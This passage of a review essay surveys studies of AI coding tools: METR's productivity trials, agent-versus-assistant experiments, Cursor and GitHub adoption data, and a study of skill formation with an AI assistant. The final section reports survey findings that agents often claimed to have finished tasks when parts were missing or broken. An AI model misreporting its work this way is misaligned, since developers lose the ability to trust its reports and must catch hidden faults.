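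Studies can underestimate the time AI saves when developers hold back some tasks. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take 60 minutes without AI. AI cuts eight of them to 57 minutes and the other two to 15, saving 114 of 600 minutes, or 19%. If she keeps those two out of the study because she dreads doing them by hand, the researchers see a saving of 24 minutes in 480, or 5%.

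METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound. That is plausible, but developers held back the tasks for which they *expected* the most help, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be badly wrong. Task selection also occurred in that first trial, in 2025. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended work.

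Time also became harder to measure because some developers worked on other tasks while an agent ran. Some participants said that the quality of their code, or the number of tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. Some were also less likely to finish tasks that the coin toss assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent reanalysis, puts the speedup at between 5% and 25% depending on the context, compared with about 6% overall. The overall figure rises to 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. The estimate depends heavily on tasks and people missing from the data.

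METR thinks it likely, partly from talking to participants, that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence for how much. It is considering several other designs. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would stop people from withholding individual tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. Giving everyone the same tasks would also keep developers from choosing which tasks to include, but they would no longer work on their own projects, which was the main strength of the original trial. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more developers to accept working without AI.

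### Assistants compared with agents

A team that already uses AI needs to know how best to work with it, which METR's trials didn't test. The closest experiments compare an assistant that answers questions with an agent that does the work.

In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) had 24 developers work on existing code of the kind a newcomer to a project has to learn. They compared GitHub Copilot's Ask mode, in which the AI answers questions in the editor, with its Agent mode, in which the AI carries out the task. This is close to comparing two patterns described earlier, one in which the agent explains and the human codes, and one in which the agent implements and the human reviews.

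The average task took 61.7% less time in Agent mode than in Ask mode. Perceived workload fell by 57.4% on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about demands such as mental effort and frustration. The code was not significantly more correct, though with only 24 developers the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

In the session records, developers moved from active collaboration to passive supervision. This may partly explain the lower workload, since watching an agent or checking its work superficially takes less effort than solving a problem with it. Appelt and Glauben worry about over-reliance and loss of skill, but time and workload on a first task can't show whether these happen.

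RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* describes a similar comparison by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI, which develops the agent OpenHands. They recruited 20 experienced Copilot users who were new to agents. Each participant used both Copilot and OpenHands, with the order and type of task randomised, so differences in skill largely cancelled out. Participants completed 60% of tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. Among those who succeeded, the agent roughly halved the time they spent actively working. The time comparison is less reliable because it leaves out failed tasks, and the tasks people completed with Copilot were probably easier on average. If so, the agent saved more time than the comparison suggests.

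Randomised comparisons of collaboration patterns remain rare. These experiments change the tool and the pattern together, so they can't show whether a team should give the same agent a whole task or work with it in small steps. The best evidence on that choice is still Kumar and colleagues' observation that participants succeeded more often when they worked in small steps, though the participants had chosen their own strategies.

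### Merged changes in companies using Cursor

Laboratory tasks end when the code works, but a company also has to review it, combine it with other changes and release it. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied a later stage, merged pull requests, using data on tens of thousands of Cursor users. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025) summarises the results for the company that sells Cursor.

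Sarkar compared organisations that were already using Cursor before it had an agent with organisations that didn't use Cursor during the study. After the agent became Cursor's default mode, merged pull requests in the first group rose by 39% relative to the trend in the second. For example, if weekly merged pull requests went from 100 to 160 in the first group and from 100 to 115 in the second, the relative increase would be 160 / 115 − 1, or about 39%.

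Attributing the gap to the agent assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without it. But organisations that bought Cursor early may have been growing faster anyway, which would exaggerate the effect. If the comparison organisations started using other companies' agents, the study would understate it.

The share of changes that teams later reverted did not change significantly, and neither did the average size of a merged request. These results are evidence against the idea that developers simply split their work into smaller pieces or merged much worse code, though teams don't revert code for faults they haven't noticed. Some of the extra requests may be work that companies had put off. According to LeadDev, prompts from the study included reorganising large files and adding documentation, which often stay in a backlog.

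Demirer and colleagues cite a 2026 version of Sarkar's paper among studies that found gains of 35% to 40%, so the estimate seems to have changed little since Cursor's summary.

### From commits to releases and users

The 2026 study by Demirer and colleagues follows software through to its release and use. It covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers and three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises in real time, and agents that work alone and return a pull request.

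The researchers used a matched event study, comparing each developer's output before and after she first used a tool with the output of a similarly active developer who never adopted it. They took the comparison developer's data from exactly one year earlier because developers who seem to work without AI today may be using it privately, and comparing adopters with them could make the tools look less useful than they are.

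People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, so the measured effect could include work they would have done anyway. To gauge this, the researchers repeated the analysis with two products that aren't AI coding tools. Subscribers to GitHub Pro were briefly more active but showed no lasting increase in commits. For Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, the increase settled at 23%. That is far below the 109% for supervised agents, so busy periods alone are unlikely to explain the agents' effect.

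The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Work by agents alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects contributed to | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

The study's headline figures, 180% more commits and 30% more releases, come from adding across the columns. They combine results for people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with results for people who adopted agents in 2025, so nobody measured these increases in a single group.

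The percentages also give every developer equal weight, regardless of output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but total commits rise by 11%. This matters because supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

The release figures cover fewer people because the researchers had to exclude developers with no releases before adopting the tool. Among Claude Code users, the estimate for commits is based on 17,346 developers, but the estimate for releases is based on only 2,800. Part of the drop from commits to releases could therefore reflect who remained in the data. The researchers found the same decline at different levels of earlier activity, which makes this less likely to be the main reason. The increase in releases was 29% for Claude Code but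 close to zero, with considerable uncertainty, for Codex and GitHub's supervised agent.

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort. They chose the model's two parameters to fit the autocomplete results. If output at one stage grows by a factor *A* while human effort at the next stays the same, output at the next stage grows by

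1 / ∛(0.25 + 0.75 / *A*³).

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula predicts 55% more files. Even with unlimited code, it would predict no more than 59%. Applying the formula four more times, starting from the 55% increase, gives 9% more releases, close to the measured 10%. The researchers used the same results to choose the parameters, so the close fit isn't an independent test of the model. But the model shows how a large increase in code could lead to only a few more releases. Supervised agents raised the number of files, commits and pull requests by more than the model predicted, perhaps because they also help with later stages.

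The explanation fits the review delays found in company data, but review may not be the only bottleneck. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some bottlenecks are technical, mechanical jobs that people have to finish because AI does them badly.

More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software, so the researchers also examined app stores. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions in Google's Chrome store rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. Google Play recovered modestly from a long decline, while SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, changed little.

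However, total use of each month's new apps during their first three months did not increase in any of the stores. The researchers measured use by downloads, except in Apple's store, where they couldn't observe downloads and used ratings instead. The share of new apps in Apple's store with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

This part of the study has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the new apps exist because of AI. It also can't show whether the additional apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet. It leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where a tool with only a few users could be worth more than many ignored apps.

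### Learning a new library with an assistant

People still have to be able to tell when the extra code is wrong. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether developers learn less when AI helps them with something new. The 52 participants used Python regularly, and more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once.

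The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to work with an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They first wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, then a program that fetched records and handled missing ones. The assistant was a chat window running GPT-4o. It had access to the participant's code and could write complete solutions, but it wasn't an agent and couldn't edit files.

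Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It had 14 questions, worth a total of 27 points, and participants had to find errors, read code and explain the ideas behind the library. The researchers wanted to measure the skills needed to check AI-written code. They left out code writing because people can easily look up syntax.

Participants with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average than those without it, a statistically significant difference. The paper describes the gap as 17%, and Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. But 4.15 of 27 points is about 15%, so the published figures don't quite match. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Participants without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and fixed them themselves, which may be how they learned.

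AI didn't significantly shorten the average time spent on the tasks, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But all 26 people with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

How people used the assistant made a big difference. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and described six patterns.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
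|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

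The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly above the average for those who worked without AI. The two people in the last row let AI write their code, much like those in the first row, but then asked questions about it. If asking these questions causes the difference, a developer could keep most of the learning by taking a few extra minutes per task.

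The experiment can't establish that asking about concepts improved scores, because participants chose their own way of working. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers, and might have scored well anyway. The groups were also very small. A new experiment could test the effect by randomly assigning some participants to ask follow-up questions.

The main comparison also has limits. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show what they remembered a month later. The researchers told them to work as fast as possible and paid everyone $150 regardless of performance, which may have encouraged people to accept the AI's code without studying it. Shen and Tamkin, who did the research at Anthropic, expect agents to reduce learning even more because agents require less thought about what to ask, but they didn't test this.

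Preventing participants from using AI was as difficult in this study as in METR's second trial. In an early pilot, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a clearer warning. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check whether participants were using AI.

### Experienced developers and longer periods

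Shen and Tamkin found lower average scores with AI at every level of coding experience, which suggests that general experience doesn't fully protect people when they learn something new. But participants spent only an hour with a new library, so the study is limited evidence about people who use agents every day for years, and it doesn't show that developers lose skills they already have.

In Sarkar's data, more experienced developers accepted agents' edits more often and were more likely to plan before asking for code. Schulz suggests experienced developers may write better requests, judge code with more confidence or give agents better-defined tasks. Each of these would make experience valuable for supervision, but higher acceptance rates could also reflect excessive trust.

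Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, Demirer and colleagues found that the tool's effect on commits stayed fairly steady for months, then rose sharply when a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, came out. This suggests the rise didn't come mainly from developers getting better at using the tool, which should have produced a more gradual increase. The researchers conclude that better models explain most of the growth over time.

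*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice site for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't enforce any restriction on AI, so someone who lets AI do the work can submit programs as good as those of someone who has practised. Yao linked these users to major contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns were consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI alongside practice and excluding those who used it in place of practice.

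This suggests that output produced with AI is a poor measure of a person's own skill, and that an occasional test without AI may reveal the gap between the two. But Yao didn't assign anyone to use AI in a particular way. Contest problems are also short and precisely defined, while supervising an agent requires knowing a particular codebase and what its users need.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why there is so little evidence on working developers. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups and usually over short periods. Usage records cover huge numbers of people, but they show what people produce with their existing skills, not whether they are gaining new ones. Because neither kind of study can currently show whether AI is already eroding skills on a large scale, the paper doesn't claim that it is.

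Many developers say that AI also helps them learn. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. In 45% of answers, developers said they did familiar tasks faster. In 36.9%, they said they did work that had been beyond their reach, and in 12.4%, new kinds of work, mainly building and directing agents. Some said they learned new skills with AI while writing down their own unwritten knowledge to guide it.

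These are the developers' own accounts, and nobody tested what they had learned. It would take months to find out whether developers who use AI for work they couldn't do before then learn enough to maintain the result.

### Less work, but demanding supervision

Measurements of time don't show how demanding the remaining work is. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 83% said agents had reduced their workload and 72% said agents had reduced the mental effort tasks required. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Apart from keeping track of changes, the activities they most often identified as demanding were understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written (59%) and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%).

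About half of the respondents (101 of 203) reported both a lower workload and at least five highly demanding activities. If the two answers were unrelated, we would expect about 52% to report both (0.83 × 0.63). A lower workload therefore doesn't seem to be associated with either easier or harder supervision.

The answers are compatible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer used to spend six hours on a feature, four on routine typing and two on difficult decisions. With an agent, she spends three hours, all of them checking unfamiliar code and deciding what to do about problems. She works fewer hours in total but does an extra hour of demanding work, and if she fills the saved time with another feature, she spends her whole day on demanding work.

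Supervision takes so much concentration partly because faulty output may look finished. About 41% of respondents often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39% often received output that was plausible but wrong. Over time, 65% had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain.

This may be why the survey's results are less favorable than those of Appelt and Glauben's experiment, where workload fell by more than half. Their participants rated short tasks and didn't have to maintain the code afterwards, while the survey asked about ordinary work over a longer period. The survey also measured only what people reported. METR's first trial is a reason to doubt developers' estimates of time saved, but developers can better judge how demanding they find their work.
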